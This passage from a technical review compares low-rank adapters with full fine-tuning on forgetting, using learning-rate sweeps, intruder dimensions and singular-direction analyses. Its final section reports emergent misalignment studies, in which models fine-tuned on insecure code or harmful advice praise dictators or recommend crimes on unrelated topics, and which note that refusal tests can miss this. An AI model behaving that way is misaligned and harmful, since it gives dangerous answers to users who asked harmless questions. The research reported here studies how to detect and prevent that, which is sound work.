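An experimenter who picks the learning rate with the largest gain for each method will compare only the first row. There, the adapter gains 8 points and loses 7.0, while full fine-tuning gains 10 and loses 10.0, so the adapter learns less and forgets less. But full fine-tuning at the middle rate also gains 8 points and loses only 6.4, so it forgets less than the adapter for the same gain.

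Now suppose that c is 0.09 for the adapter. Its entry in the first row becomes a gain of 8 and a loss of 5.8. The comparison at a single learning rate leads to the same conclusion as before, but now the adapter has the better frontier. Results at one learning rate therefore can't distinguish a method that protects old abilities from one that only makes a smaller change.

### The sweep by Liu, Wang and Zhang

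Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared frontiers between learning and forgetting over several learning rates. Most of their experiments used a version of GPT-2 with about 123 million weights, which they trained from scratch on 8 billion tokens of web text and then fine-tuned on mathematics, code or general instructions. They measured learning by the loss on unseen examples of the new task, and forgetting by the loss on unseen web text.

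The rise in loss on the web text is the average of log π0 − log π over its tokens. This is the formula for the forward KL, except that the text comes from the web rather than from π0, so this measure of forgetting is also a rough measure of policy drift.

On the mathematics data, they tried four learning rates for full fine-tuning, from 0.00005 to 0.0005, and five for adapters of rank 4, 8, 32 and 128, from 0.0005 to 0.01. They evaluated the models every 300 steps and included all of these checkpoints in the learning-forgetting frontiers. For every adapter checkpoint, they found a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. They tried more settings for adapters than for full fine-tuning, so the size of the search doesn't explain the adapters' worse results. Higher ranks also generally gave better frontiers, the opposite of what one would expect if a tighter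 rank limit protected old abilities.

They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for one pass over the mathematics instructions Biderman and colleagues had used, with four learning rates for each method and adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256. Full fine-tuning again had the better frontier.

Liu and colleagues argue that the two papers are compatible. When they compared each method only at the learning rate that gave its best mathematics score, they reproduced the 2024 result, in which adapters learned less and forgot less. At lower rates, full fine-tuning tended to learn more and forget less. Oddly, the rank-64 adapter in their reproduction forgot more than the rank-256 adapter. This was mainly because rank 256 had failed to train at the highest learning rate, so they compared it at a lower one.

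The disagreement about code is unresolved because the 7-billion-parameter test covered only mathematics, where the 2024 results had already leaned toward full fine-tuning. The strongest evidence for adapters is the 18.5-point gap after instruction tuning on code. A sweep of learning rates on the same model and data would show how much of that gap remains. The GPT-2 results make it plausible that much of it would disappear, but that model is very small, and its adapters needed unusually high learning rates.

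### Why a smaller update can be a good bargain

The squared cost in the example follows from two approximations that Liu and colleagues use in their theory. If ΔW is the change in a weight matrix and G is the gradient of the new task's loss, then for small changes the new loss falls in proportion to the overlap between ΔW and −G. Doubling the change doubles the gain. The old loss behaves differently because pre-training has already brought it near a minimum, where its slope is close to zero. They approximate the damage as

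½ × average of ‖ΔW x‖²,

where x runs over the layer's inputs on pre-training text. Doubling the change multiplies this by four.

Shrinking an update to 90 percent of its size therefore loses 10 percent of the gain but removes 19 percent of the damage. Halving it loses half the gain but removes three quarters of the damage. This tradeoff applies to both full updates and adapters, and it explains why full fine-tuning appears to cause especially severe forgetting in runs tuned for the highest possible new-task score. The damage depends on how large the change is and how strongly the model's old inputs activate it. The rank of ΔW does not appear in the formula.

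The approximations hold only for small updates, so they can't explain a model whose accuracy falls most of the way to chance. They do suggest that a fair test of low rank should scale both kinds of update to the same gain and then compare the damage.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* mainly studies how forgetting depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Liu and colleagues pre-trained one GPT-2 with AdamW, a common version of Adam, and another with Muon, a newer optimizer whose updates have nearly full rank. Full fine-tuning gave the best frontier when it used the same optimizer as pre-training. For the Muon-trained model, fine-tuning with Muon gave a better trade-off than fine-tuning with AdamW, which would be surprising if high rank were itself a major cause of forgetting.

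Their explanation is that each optimizer shapes the typical inputs to a model's layers, and that later updates do less damage when they fit that shape. They prove a version of this claim, but under strong assumptions about how the inputs behave. An optimizer mismatch probably doesn't explain the 2024 results, because Biderman and colleagues used a variant of Lion, which Liu and colleagues place in the same family as Adam.

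### Lower learning rates on helpful and harmless data

The experiments so far mostly trained models on mathematics or code. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) used alignment data in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They trained four 1-billion-parameter models, without adapters, to reproduce the preferred responses in Anthropic's collection of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers. They tried a range of learning rates, kept each rate constant after a short warm-up, and tracked the average score on six multiple-choice tests of general ability.

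All four models lost some general ability, but when two runs reached the same training loss, the one with the lower learning rate kept more of it. Learning less, at least as measured by training loss, therefore does not fully explain the benefit of the lower rate. A second instruction dataset, Tülu 3, gave similar results, although most of the forgetting on that dataset happened early in training.

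Rofin and colleagues call the low learning rate an implicit regularizer, the term other researchers use for the rank limit. To see what it preserves, they found the main directions of the model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning and measured the average angle between the two sets. At any given training loss, these directions had rotated further when the learning rate was higher.

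They trace the effect to single training steps. The angle by which a step rotates the activations grows roughly in proportion to the step's length, but each increase in length lowers the loss by less. If a step of length a rotates the activations by a and reduces the loss from 1 to (1 − a)², then a step of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.19, so it rotates the activations by 0.1/0.19 ≈ 0.53 per unit of improvement. A step of 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.96 and rotates them by 0.83 per unit. Reaching the same loss with large steps therefore rotates the activations further, provided that the rotations from successive steps add up instead of cancelling out.

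The safe range of learning rates also depends on the starting model, because the same change in weights shifts some models' outputs more than others. Rofin and colleagues estimated this sensitivity by adding small random noise to each model's weights and measuring the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. For noise with variance σ², the small-step formula KL ≈ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ gives an average KL divergence of ½σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of F.

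In the models Rofin and colleagues studied, sensitivity rose during pre-training as developers lowered the learning rate, and later checkpoints forgot more in fine-tuning. In SmolLM3, forgetting increased suddenly when its developers began to lower the rate. This evidence is correlational. When Rofin and colleagues continued SmolLM3's pre-training for 2,000 steps with and without lowering the rate, the two runs did not differ in sensitivity. They suspect this was because the test was too short or used different data. Still, a fine-tuning rate that does little harm to one model can do much more to another, so a comparison of adapters with full fine-tuning needs a new learning-rate sweep for each starting model.

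These results establish that the learning rate alone can produce the pattern that other researchers attribute to low rank, but not that it explains the whole difference between adapters and full fine-tuning. The paper's main comparisons also use training loss rather than performance on new examples, so they can't show which rate gives the best overall model. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2026), which Rofin and colleagues cite, partly addresses this by reporting that lower learning rates improved the balance between performance on the new task and general ability.

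### Adapters compared with other adapters

The most carefully controlled evidence in favour of low-rank adapters compares them only with other parameter-efficient methods. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, tested ordinary LoRA against five alternatives with roughly the same number of trainable parameters. DoRA adjusts the length and direction of weight vectors separately. PiSSA starts from the strongest singular directions of the original weights, and MiLoRA from the weakest. OFT and HRA multiply the weights by rotations or reflections instead of adding an update to them.

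They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and on code, and an image generator, FLUX.2, on pictures of a particular cat. They tried five learning rates for each language method and eight for each image method, and picked the rate by task performance on separate validation data. They ran every setting with three random seeds. For the language models, they measured forgetting by the rise in loss on 200 Wikipedia articles. For the image model, they measured how far its pictures for unrelated prompts had changed.

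LoRA forgot least in nine of the twelve comparisons. Choosing the learning rate with two seeds and measuring forgetting on the third reduced the count to eight. No alternative forgot least in more than one comparison under either procedure.

This is good evidence that ordinary LoRA is a conservative choice among adapters, but the count includes no fully tuned models. In some of the comparisons where LoRA forgot less, it also learned less. DoRA had higher average task scores than LoRA in 10 of 14 comparisons, usually with slightly more forgetting. In the coding tests with Llama, PiSSA solved 40.5 percent of one set of problems and LoRA solved 37.0 percent, but PiSSA's loss on Wikipedia text rose four times as much as LoRA's.

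The separate results for LoRA on mathematics help to distinguish the effect of rank from the effect of learning rate:

| Model | LoRA rank | Chosen learning rate | GSM8K (%) | Rise in loss on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 0.001 | 83.1 | 0.0237 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 0.00001 | 83.2 | 0.0020 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.00003 | 83.7 | 0.0038 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 0.0003 | 70.8 | 0.0285 |
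| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.0003 | 71.7 | 0.0372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 0.0003 | 71.9 | 0.0486 |

In Qwen, the smallest adapter caused about twelve times as much forgetting as the next smallest, although their accuracy was almost the same. Its learning rate was 100 times higher. At that learning rate, a very low rank did not protect the model from forgetting, and this adapter caused more forgetting than any of the five alternatives of similar size.

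On Llama, all three adapters used the same learning rate, and forgetting rose with rank. The rank-30 adapter forgot 70 percent more than the rank-7 adapter and scored about one point higher. So rank seems to affect forgetting when the learning rate is fixed. DoRA and MiLoRA showed the same trend on Llama, but PiSSA on Qwen forgot almost exactly the same amount at ranks 7, 14 and 28 with a fixed learning rate.

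Rank and learning rate don't fully determine how much a model forgets. When fine-tuning methods had the same learning rate and similar capacity, models trained with PiSSA forgot the most in all 39 complete language comparisons, including those against LoRA at equal rank. Researchers have looked for an explanation in the directions of the weight changes.

Few other comparisons are as careful about learning rates. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that propose adapter methods and found that only seven clearly document choosing each method's rate from at least three candidates on separate validation data. They also found that *PEFT-Arena* (2026), which compares how adapters balance learning and retention, used one learning rate for all methods and one run per setting. Adapters usually need a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does, and the best rate also varies among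 adapter methods. A shared rate can therefore make one method appear to forget less only because the rate is too low for it to learn properly.

### A penalty on top of the rank limit

If a low rank already kept forgetting as low as possible, an explicit penalty on the adapter's weights would have nothing left to improve. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, tested such a penalty under the name LaLoRA. Before fine-tuning, they run the model on a small sample of text that stands in for its pre-training data and estimate how sensitive the old predictions are to each adapter weight. They then add a term to the training loss, which in its simplest form is

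(λ/2) × sum over adapter weights of Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)².

Here wᵢ⁰ is the weight's starting value, Fᵢ is its Fisher value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method is elastic weight consolidation applied only to A and B. Unlike the rank limit, the penalty restricts the size of changes, especially where they would disturb old predictions.

Adapters start with B at zero, which makes the gradient for A zero too. If the Fisher values are computed at exactly that point, the simple penalty therefore acts only on B. Increasing A during training could then partly offset the penalty's effect, since the model's output depends on the product BA. Sliwa and colleagues also developed versions that account for interactions between weights, including those between A and B.

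In tests on a Llama model learning mathematics, LaLoRA's penalty on weight changes improved the trade-off between learning and forgetting, and raising the penalty strength λ favored retention. LaLoRA also achieved a better trade-off than methods that use activation patterns or singular vectors to choose which weights to protect. The rank limit alone therefore left some forgetting that an explicit regularizer could prevent. Because LaLoRA doesn't penalize changes in outputs, the result doesn't show how much an adapter would benefit from a KL penalty.

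## Which weight directions change, and why equal rank can mean unequal forgetting, 2024 to 2026

PiSSA adapters forgot more than ordinary LoRA adapters at the same rank and learning rate. The two methods start training in different directions of the weight matrix. Rank limits how many directions an adapter can change, but it doesn't determine which directions change or how far. Since 2024, several groups have compared weight matrices before and after fine-tuning to see whether the direction and size of the changes explain forgetting.

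### Singular directions in a two-by-two matrix

Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece maps one input direction to one output direction and scales its length by a number called the singular value. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. For example, the matrix W0 with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1, and its strongest direction is (1, 1).

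A rank-one change from fine-tuning can strengthen a direction the weight matrix already has or bring in a new one. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1, with directions along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Raising the first singular value from 3 to 4 gives rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5) and leaves both directions unchanged. Adding 4 to the top-left entry of the original matrix gives rows (6, 1) and (1, 2) and moves both directions. The strongest direction is now about (0.97, 0.23), with a singular value of 6.2. Its cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 0.85 with (1, 1) and 0.53 with (1, −1).

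In two dimensions, any new direction has a similarity of at least 0.71 with one of the old ones. In a matrix 4,096 entries wide, a new direction can have a similarity as low as 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016 with each old one.

### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for such new directions, which they call intruder dimensions. A singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a threshold ε. They counted the intruders among the ten strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix and summed the counts across the model, repeating this for many values of ε.

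Shuttleworth and colleagues used the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and mathematics, and also trained RoBERTa-Base on six classification tasks. The fully tuned models had almost no intruders among their strongest vectors. Adapters produced them at ranks up to 256 in Llama and up to 16 in RoBERTa, but a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. When they looked beyond the ten strongest vectors, however, the fully tuned code model had about as many intruders as the adapter-trained ones.

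The product BA seems to be part of the cause. If A and B are both twice as strong along one direction as along another, BA can be four times as strong along it. Freezing A with equal singular values and training only B sharply reduced the number of strong intruder dimensions.

The RoBERTa adapters forgot less than full fine-tuning on all six tasks, as measured by the loss on a sample of pre-training text. Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute this to LoRA itself, because the models had learned the new tasks about equally well. On four tasks, accuracy differed by no more than about a point, but on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, full fine-tuning was up to 3.7 points ahead. Full fine-tuning was also run at only one learning rate, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have forgotten as little as LoRA at a lower rate.

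How much an adapter forgot depended on its learning rate and scaling factor α. The same group trained a rank-8 adapter on MultiNLI at different learning rates. After five passes, accuracy was similar at every rate, but higher rates produced more intruders and more forgetting. At high rates, the adapter forgot more than full fine-tuning did. Rank-64 adapters had few or no intruders with α = 128, but with α = 8 they had many and forgot more.

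The number of intruders correlated strongly with forgetting in the RoBERTa runs (rank correlation 0.97) and less strongly in the Llama models (0.59). But a higher learning rate also makes the whole update larger, so the correlation doesn't establish that intruders cause the forgetting.

### Shrinking the intruders

To test for a causal effect, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest intruder in each weight matrix and multiplied its singular value by a factor λ, without further training. The new matrix is

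W = W0 + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ,

where u, v and σ are the intruder's output direction, input direction and singular value. The table gives percentage changes relative to the unedited fine-tuned model.

| Model and new task | Rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 1 | −0.6 | −11.0 | −8.3 | −14.5 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 8 | 0.0 | −33.2 | −1.6 | −50.6 |
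| Llama-2, mathematics | 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| Llama-2, mathematics | 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| Llama-2, code | 16 | −0.1 | −13.2 | −1.6 | −37.5 |
| Llama-2, code | 64 | +0.3 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −12.7 |

Shrinking the intruder dimensions slightly usually reduced forgetting and removed little of what the model had learned in fine-tuning, but shrinking them more sometimes removed much of it. Enlarging them increased forgetting.

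This shows that the intruders do harm at their full strength, but not that they do more harm than the rest of the update. Under Liu and colleagues' approximation, shrinking any update to 70 percent of its size keeps 70 percent of the gain and only 49 percent of the damage. As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank a neighbouring singular vector that came from the original model, and forgetting rose. But that edit was likely to do harm because it weakens something the original model used. Shrinking the whole adapter update by the same amount would better test whether intruders are more harmful than the rest of the update.

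Intruders also built up when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new one. At every adapter rank, performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning, and it fell fastest at the lowest ranks. The rank limit applied to each adapter separately, so the merged changes could reach six times that rank. Similarly, if a developer merges one adapter after SFT and trains another on preferences, the combined change can exceed the rank limit of either adapter.

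### Strong, middle and weak starting directions

PiSSA and MiLoRA let researchers choose the starting directions of A and B. Both methods decompose W0, load r of its components into A and B, and freeze the rest. The adapter and the frozen remainder add up to W0, so training still starts at π0. PiSSA uses the strongest components, which its designers expected to be the most useful for learning. MiLoRA uses the weakest, which its designers expected to interfere least with old knowledge. The choice sets only the starting directions, because training can rotate A and B away from them.

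Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026), in *Least but not Last*, extended the idea to any run of r neighbouring pieces. Their main experiment used an image classifier, ViT-B, which had learned to recognize the ImageNet photographs. They fine-tuned it on eleven other image collections for up to 200 passes, with rank-32 adapters and a learning rate of 0.00002. Forgetting is the number of percentage points by which accuracy on ImageNet changed. Two of the collections, CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) and Stanford Cars, show the pattern:

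| Weights trained | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | Forgetting | Cars accuracy (%) | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.6 | 6.2 | 83.5 | 8.8 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 92.7 | 6.5 | 80.8 | 12.1 |
| Strongest pieces (PiSSA) | 93.0 | 8.2 | 81.8 | 9.6 |
| Middle pieces, from number 256 of 768 | 93.1 | 2.6 | 82.0 | 3.9 |
| Weakest pieces (MiLoRA) | 93.0 | 3.4 | 81.1 | 4.9 |

Across the eleven collections, ImageNet accuracy fell by an average of 8.8 points with ordinary LoRA, 7.1 with full fine-tuning, 6.5 with PiSSA and 2.6 with the middle pieces. The four methods' average accuracies on the new tasks were within 0.7 points of one another. Ordinary LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning on nine of the eleven collections.

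Adapters with the same nominal rank and nearly the same accuracy differed more than threefold in forgetting, and a low rank did not guarantee less forgetting than full fine-tuning. But all the methods used the same learning rate, which makes their ranking less reliable. PiSSA's A and B start out large because they are initialized from the largest singular components of W0. When A is larger, the same small step in B changes the product BA more, so a shared learning rate gives the methods steps of different sizes as well as different directions.

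Quercia and colleagues measured how the weights changed along their original singular directions. Adapters initialized from the strongest or the weakest directions disturbed the strongest ones more than adapters initialized from the middle did. This happened even with MiLoRA, which starts from the weakest directions and freezes the strongest.

They repeated the comparison on Llama-2-7B, mostly at rank 128, but without ordinary LoRA or full fine-tuning. Here they measured forgetting as the cross-entropy between the original model's predictions and the fine-tuned model's, which equals the forward KL plus a constant if the targets are full probabilities. At high learning rates, the middle pieces gave about 43 percent accuracy on mathematics and a forgetting score between 3.6 and 3.8, while PiSSA and MiLoRA were unstable and some of their runs failed. The middle pieces therefore made high learning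 rates safer, but the lowest forgetting score in the mathematics comparison was 3.3, from PiSSA at a much lower learning rate, with 39.5 percent accuracy.

### The size of the change

Li and colleagues' 2026 comparison of adapter methods recorded how far each adapter moved the weights, so we can roughly separate the size of the change from its direction. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B after training on mathematics. Size is the norm of the weight change as a percentage of the norm of the original weights. All nine settings reached between 70.0 and 71.9 percent accuracy.

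| Method | Rank | Size of weight change (%) | Rise in loss on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 7 | 2.17 | 0.0285 |
| LoRA | 15 | 2.85 | 0.0372 |
| LoRA | 30 | 3.71 | 0.0486 |
| MiLoRA | 7 | 1.85 | 0.0486 |
| MiLoRA | 15 | 2.46 | 0.0685 |
| MiLoRA | 30 | 3.28 | 0.0942 |
| PiSSA | 7 | 1.80 | 0.1084 |
| PiSSA | 15 | 2.31 | 0.1521 |
| PiSSA | 30 | 1.06 | 0.0650 |

For ordinary LoRA, the size of the weight change and the amount of forgetting both rose by about 70 percent between rank 7 and rank 30. The learning rate was the same at all three ranks, so the apparent effect of rank could be due entirely to the size of the change. Size also helps explain why the unusual rank-7 adapter on Qwen2.5-7B caused twelve times as much forgetting as the rank-14 adapter. The rank-7 adapter changed the weights by 8.15 percent, while the rank-14 adapter changed them by 0.15 percent.

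The size of the weight change can't explain why PiSSA caused more forgetting than LoRA. At rank 30, PiSSA's weight change was less than a third as large as LoRA's, yet it caused a third more forgetting. Rank can't explain the gap either. A PiSSA or MiLoRA adapter of rank r both removes its starting pieces and adds new ones, so its total change can have a rank of up to 2r. But a rank-7 PiSSA adapter, whose total change has a rank of at most 14, caused almost three times as much forgetting as a rank-15 LoRA adapter, with a smaller weight change. The direction of the change is therefore the most likely reason, although nine settings on one model are too few to determine how large its effect is.

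### Restoring the original directions

Li and colleagues also edited the trained models to find out which directions mattered. Restoring the original singular values while keeping the new directions barely affected accuracy, so most of what the models had learned was in the directions rather than the singular values.

They then sorted the singular directions of each matrix by their original strength, divided them into thirds, and restored one third at a time. Restoring the strongest third reduced forgetting the most in 106 of 108 language models, and on average for all six adapter methods, including MiLoRA. It also reduced forgetting the most in the image generator. This held even when restoring another third meant a larger edit, so the benefit doesn't come only from undoing the most change.

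The effect on the new task was far less consistent. The next table gives the mathematics results at the largest adapter sizes. The share of forgetting removed is the drop in Wikipedia loss after the edit divided by the rise caused by training.

| Method | Qwen: forgetting removed (%) | Qwen: accuracy change (points) | Llama: forgetting removed (%) | Llama: accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
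| LoRA | 68 | −1.0 | 52 | −27.4 |
| DoRA | 57 | −0.2 | 45 | −27.0 |
| PiSSA | 98 | −87.3 | 97 | −71.2 |
| MiLoRA | 49 | 0.0 | 52 | −5.8 |
| OFT | 76 | +1.0 | 93 | −19.0 |
| HRA | 82 | −77.6 | 90 | −11.1 |

For PiSSA, restoring the strongest third of the original directions undid almost all of the forgetting and almost all of the learning. For LoRA on Qwen, it removed two thirds of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by one point, but the same edit on Llama lowered accuracy by 27 points. So changes to the strongest original directions reliably contribute to forgetting, but in some models learning the new task also depends on those changes. Protecting these directions in every model would sometimes prevent learning.

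Each third's effect on forgetting also depends on the other two. Restoring the middle third of the LoRA-trained Llama model increased its forgetting by about a third, apparently because the adapted directions had come to depend on one another.

### Update norm and depth in a simplified transformer

Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, studied size and direction mathematically. Their model reduces a transformer to one attention head that repeats in every layer. Each token is a point, and each layer moves the points according to a value matrix V. With enough layers, the points gather around V's strongest direction. The researchers use a shift in where the points gather as a proxy for forgetting.

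Suppose V is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its singular values are 3 and 1, a gap of 2. A rank-one update of size s along (1, 1) raises the first value to 3 + s, and the strongest direction stays the same however large s is. An update of the same size and rank along (1, −1) raises the second value to 1 + s. Nothing happens to the strongest direction until s passes 2, when it switches to (1, −1). For any symmetric update, the gathering place stays close to the original one if

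gap + a > 2‖b‖ + ‖E‖,

and the right side is small compared with the left. Here a is the update's strength along the leading direction, b is the part that tilts that direction, and E is the part that acts only on the others. Rank doesn't appear in the condition.

A second result is that random updates partly cancel when they differ from layer to layer, so in a network of L layers they have a lasting effect only if their size grows roughly in proportion to √L. Koubbi and colleagues checked this by adding random matrices of rank 4 to 256 to Qwen 3 0.6B, a small language model. The loss on ordinary text stayed low until the matrices reached a certain norm and then climbed, and the rank made no difference.

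Rank did make a difference with trained adapters. Trained updates of rank 8 and 32 overlapped with the strongest direction of the value matrix more than random updates of the same rank would. This matches Li and colleagues' finding that changes to strong directions do the most damage, and it means that a lower rank can concentrate the change in those directions.

A small weight change can have a larger effect in a deeper network. Koubbi and colleagues prove that a small enough update leaves the groups that tokens form nearly intact for a certain number of layers, but that, under further assumptions, some tokens leave their group in a deeper network. In Qwen 3 0.6B, they recorded the first layer at which the adapted model's activations differed from the original's by more than 20 percent. That layer moved from about layer 28, the last, to about layer 16 during training. The theorems leave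 out the feed-forward layers and the training process, so they can't predict how much a particular adapter will forget.

### What a KL penalty registers

A KL penalty is computed from the model's outputs, so by the small-step formula it depends on both the size and the direction of a weight change. A rank limit is the same for the rank-15 LoRA and PiSSA adapters, although PiSSA raised the loss on Wikipedia text four times as much as LoRA. A KL penalty computed on that text would have been larger for PiSSA and would have pushed its training toward less damaging changes.

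None of these experiments used a KL penalty, so this is an inference from the formula. It also depends on the prompts, because an intruder dimension that mainly affects the model's predictions on text unlike the training responses would add little to the penalty. Measures of the weights don't depend on which text is sampled, but how well they predict forgetting varies by model. For example, the number of intruder dimensions tracked forgetting more closely in RoBERTa than in Llama.

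## Rank-one adapters that change behaviour broadly, 2025 to 2026

Fine-tuning on one topic can change how a model behaves on unrelated ones, even when the model keeps its abilities and answers as fluently as before. Restricting the adapter to a low rank does not prevent this. Research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave generally, shows that even rank-one adapters can produce the effect.

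### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws but never mentioned them. The fine-tuned model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, and 6 percent on a wider set of 48.

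Most later experiments use the same scoring method. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence requirement excludes garbled text.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course, and most of the misbehaviour disappeared. They concluded that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself. Nadaf did not find this difference in the answers of a 14-billion-parameter model. The model's misalignment rate was 1.8 to 5.2 percent after training on the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version.

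Fine-tuning on insecure code has a weak effect on most open models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues therefore built datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Models fine-tuned on these datasets give misaligned answers more often, and their answers are more coherent.

### A single direction per matrix

The same group used these datasets to produce emergent misalignment in models as small as half a billion parameters, with rank-one adapters in only a few layers, as Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) recount in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. Each adapter could shift its layer's output along only one line.

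Rao, Gong and colleagues independently reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, once with a single rank-one adapter and once with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. Misalignment rose sharply in both cases. The rank-one adapter's scaling factor α/r was 128 times that of the rank-32 adapters, which allowed large changes despite the low rank.

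The models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but on a standard test they did not become noticeably more willing to answer harmful requests. A developer who checked only refusals could have missed the change. Rao and colleagues also warn that some findings about emergent misalignment depend on superficial features of the data. In their first runs, a few dozen examples of good advice seemed to correct the model's behaviour and protect it against further bad training, but most of the protection disappeared once the good answers were as short as the bad ones.

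### Adapters and full fine-tuning on the same harmful data

These experiments show that a rank limit does not prevent emergent misalignment, but it might reduce it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. The table gives the share of all answers from the instruction-tuned version that were both coherent and misaligned.

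| Weights trained | After insecure code (%) | After bad medical advice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, rank 1 | 10.4 | – |
| Adapter, rank 8 | 7.4 | – |
| Adapter, rank 32 | 5.1 | 25.1 |
| Adapter, rank 64 | 1.3 | – |
| All | 0.1 | 22.1 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code changed behaviour most broadly under the lowest rank limit. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice affected answers on other topics with both methods, slightly more often with the adapter.

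The comparison between ranks comes from one random seed and one learning rate, but Drake and Eberstadt used further seeds to compare rank 32 with full fine-tuning on insecure code. Across four of these seeds, misalignment averaged 3.4 percent with the adapter and 0.3 percent with full fine-tuning. When they varied the learning rate, misalignment stayed higher with rank 1 than with rank 64 wherever both adapters had learned the task, though the rank-1 adapter learned nothing at the lowest rate. Misalignment with full fine-tuning stayed near zero throughout, including in a run whose training loss matched the adapter's.

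Fully tuned models often answered ordinary questions with code, which could have hidden misaligned opinions. To check this, the researchers prompted a fully tuned coding model to reason in words first. The share of prose answers rose from about a quarter to about nine tenths, and at most 1.8 percent of the coherent ones were misaligned.

Rank may not have caused the differences among the adapters. Every rank-64 adapter reached a lower training loss than every rank-one adapter, so the effect of rank cannot be separated from the effect of how far training had gone. The pattern also did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models of the same family, where insecure code had little effect at any rank. The results therefore give no reason to expect low-rank adapters to be more dangerous in general, but they contradict the idea that a lower rank reliably keeps a behavioural change narrow.

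### A KL penalty on other topics

Turner, Soligo and their colleagues then tried to train a model to give bad medical advice without misbehaving elsewhere. They added a KL penalty for any departure from π0 on non-medical prompts, but did not penalize changes to the model's medical answers. The penalty kept the misalignment narrow. But when they continued training without it, the misalignment soon spread to other topics again.

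Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, tested the same idea on Qwen3-8B. They had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and minimized

loss on medical data + β × average KL(π‖π0) on the 300 examples.

This penalty is reverse KL, as in RLHF, but computed on prompts chosen to represent behaviour that should stay the same. Of the seven methods they compared, it and DPO on the same examples gave the best trade-offs between learning the medical behaviour and staying aligned elsewhere.

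Adding the 300 examples to the training data did not help and slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. A likely reason is that the model did not write the example answers. Training on them teaches it to imitate those particular answers, while the penalty keeps its whole next-token distribution near π0.

Kaczér and colleagues ran the clearest comparison with the rank held fixed. They trained rank-32 adapters on four harmful datasets, with and without a KL penalty. Their penalty covered the harmful training data itself, so it also resisted the narrow behaviour. These are the misalignment rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

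| Training data | Other topics, no penalty (%) | Other topics, penalty (%) | Same topic, no penalty (%) | Same topic, penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The adapter alone did not confine the misalignment to the training topic. Adding a penalty on outputs removed 90 to 92 percent of the misalignment on other topics and 31 to 62 percent of it on the training topic. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is the same on all four datasets, and a 32-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

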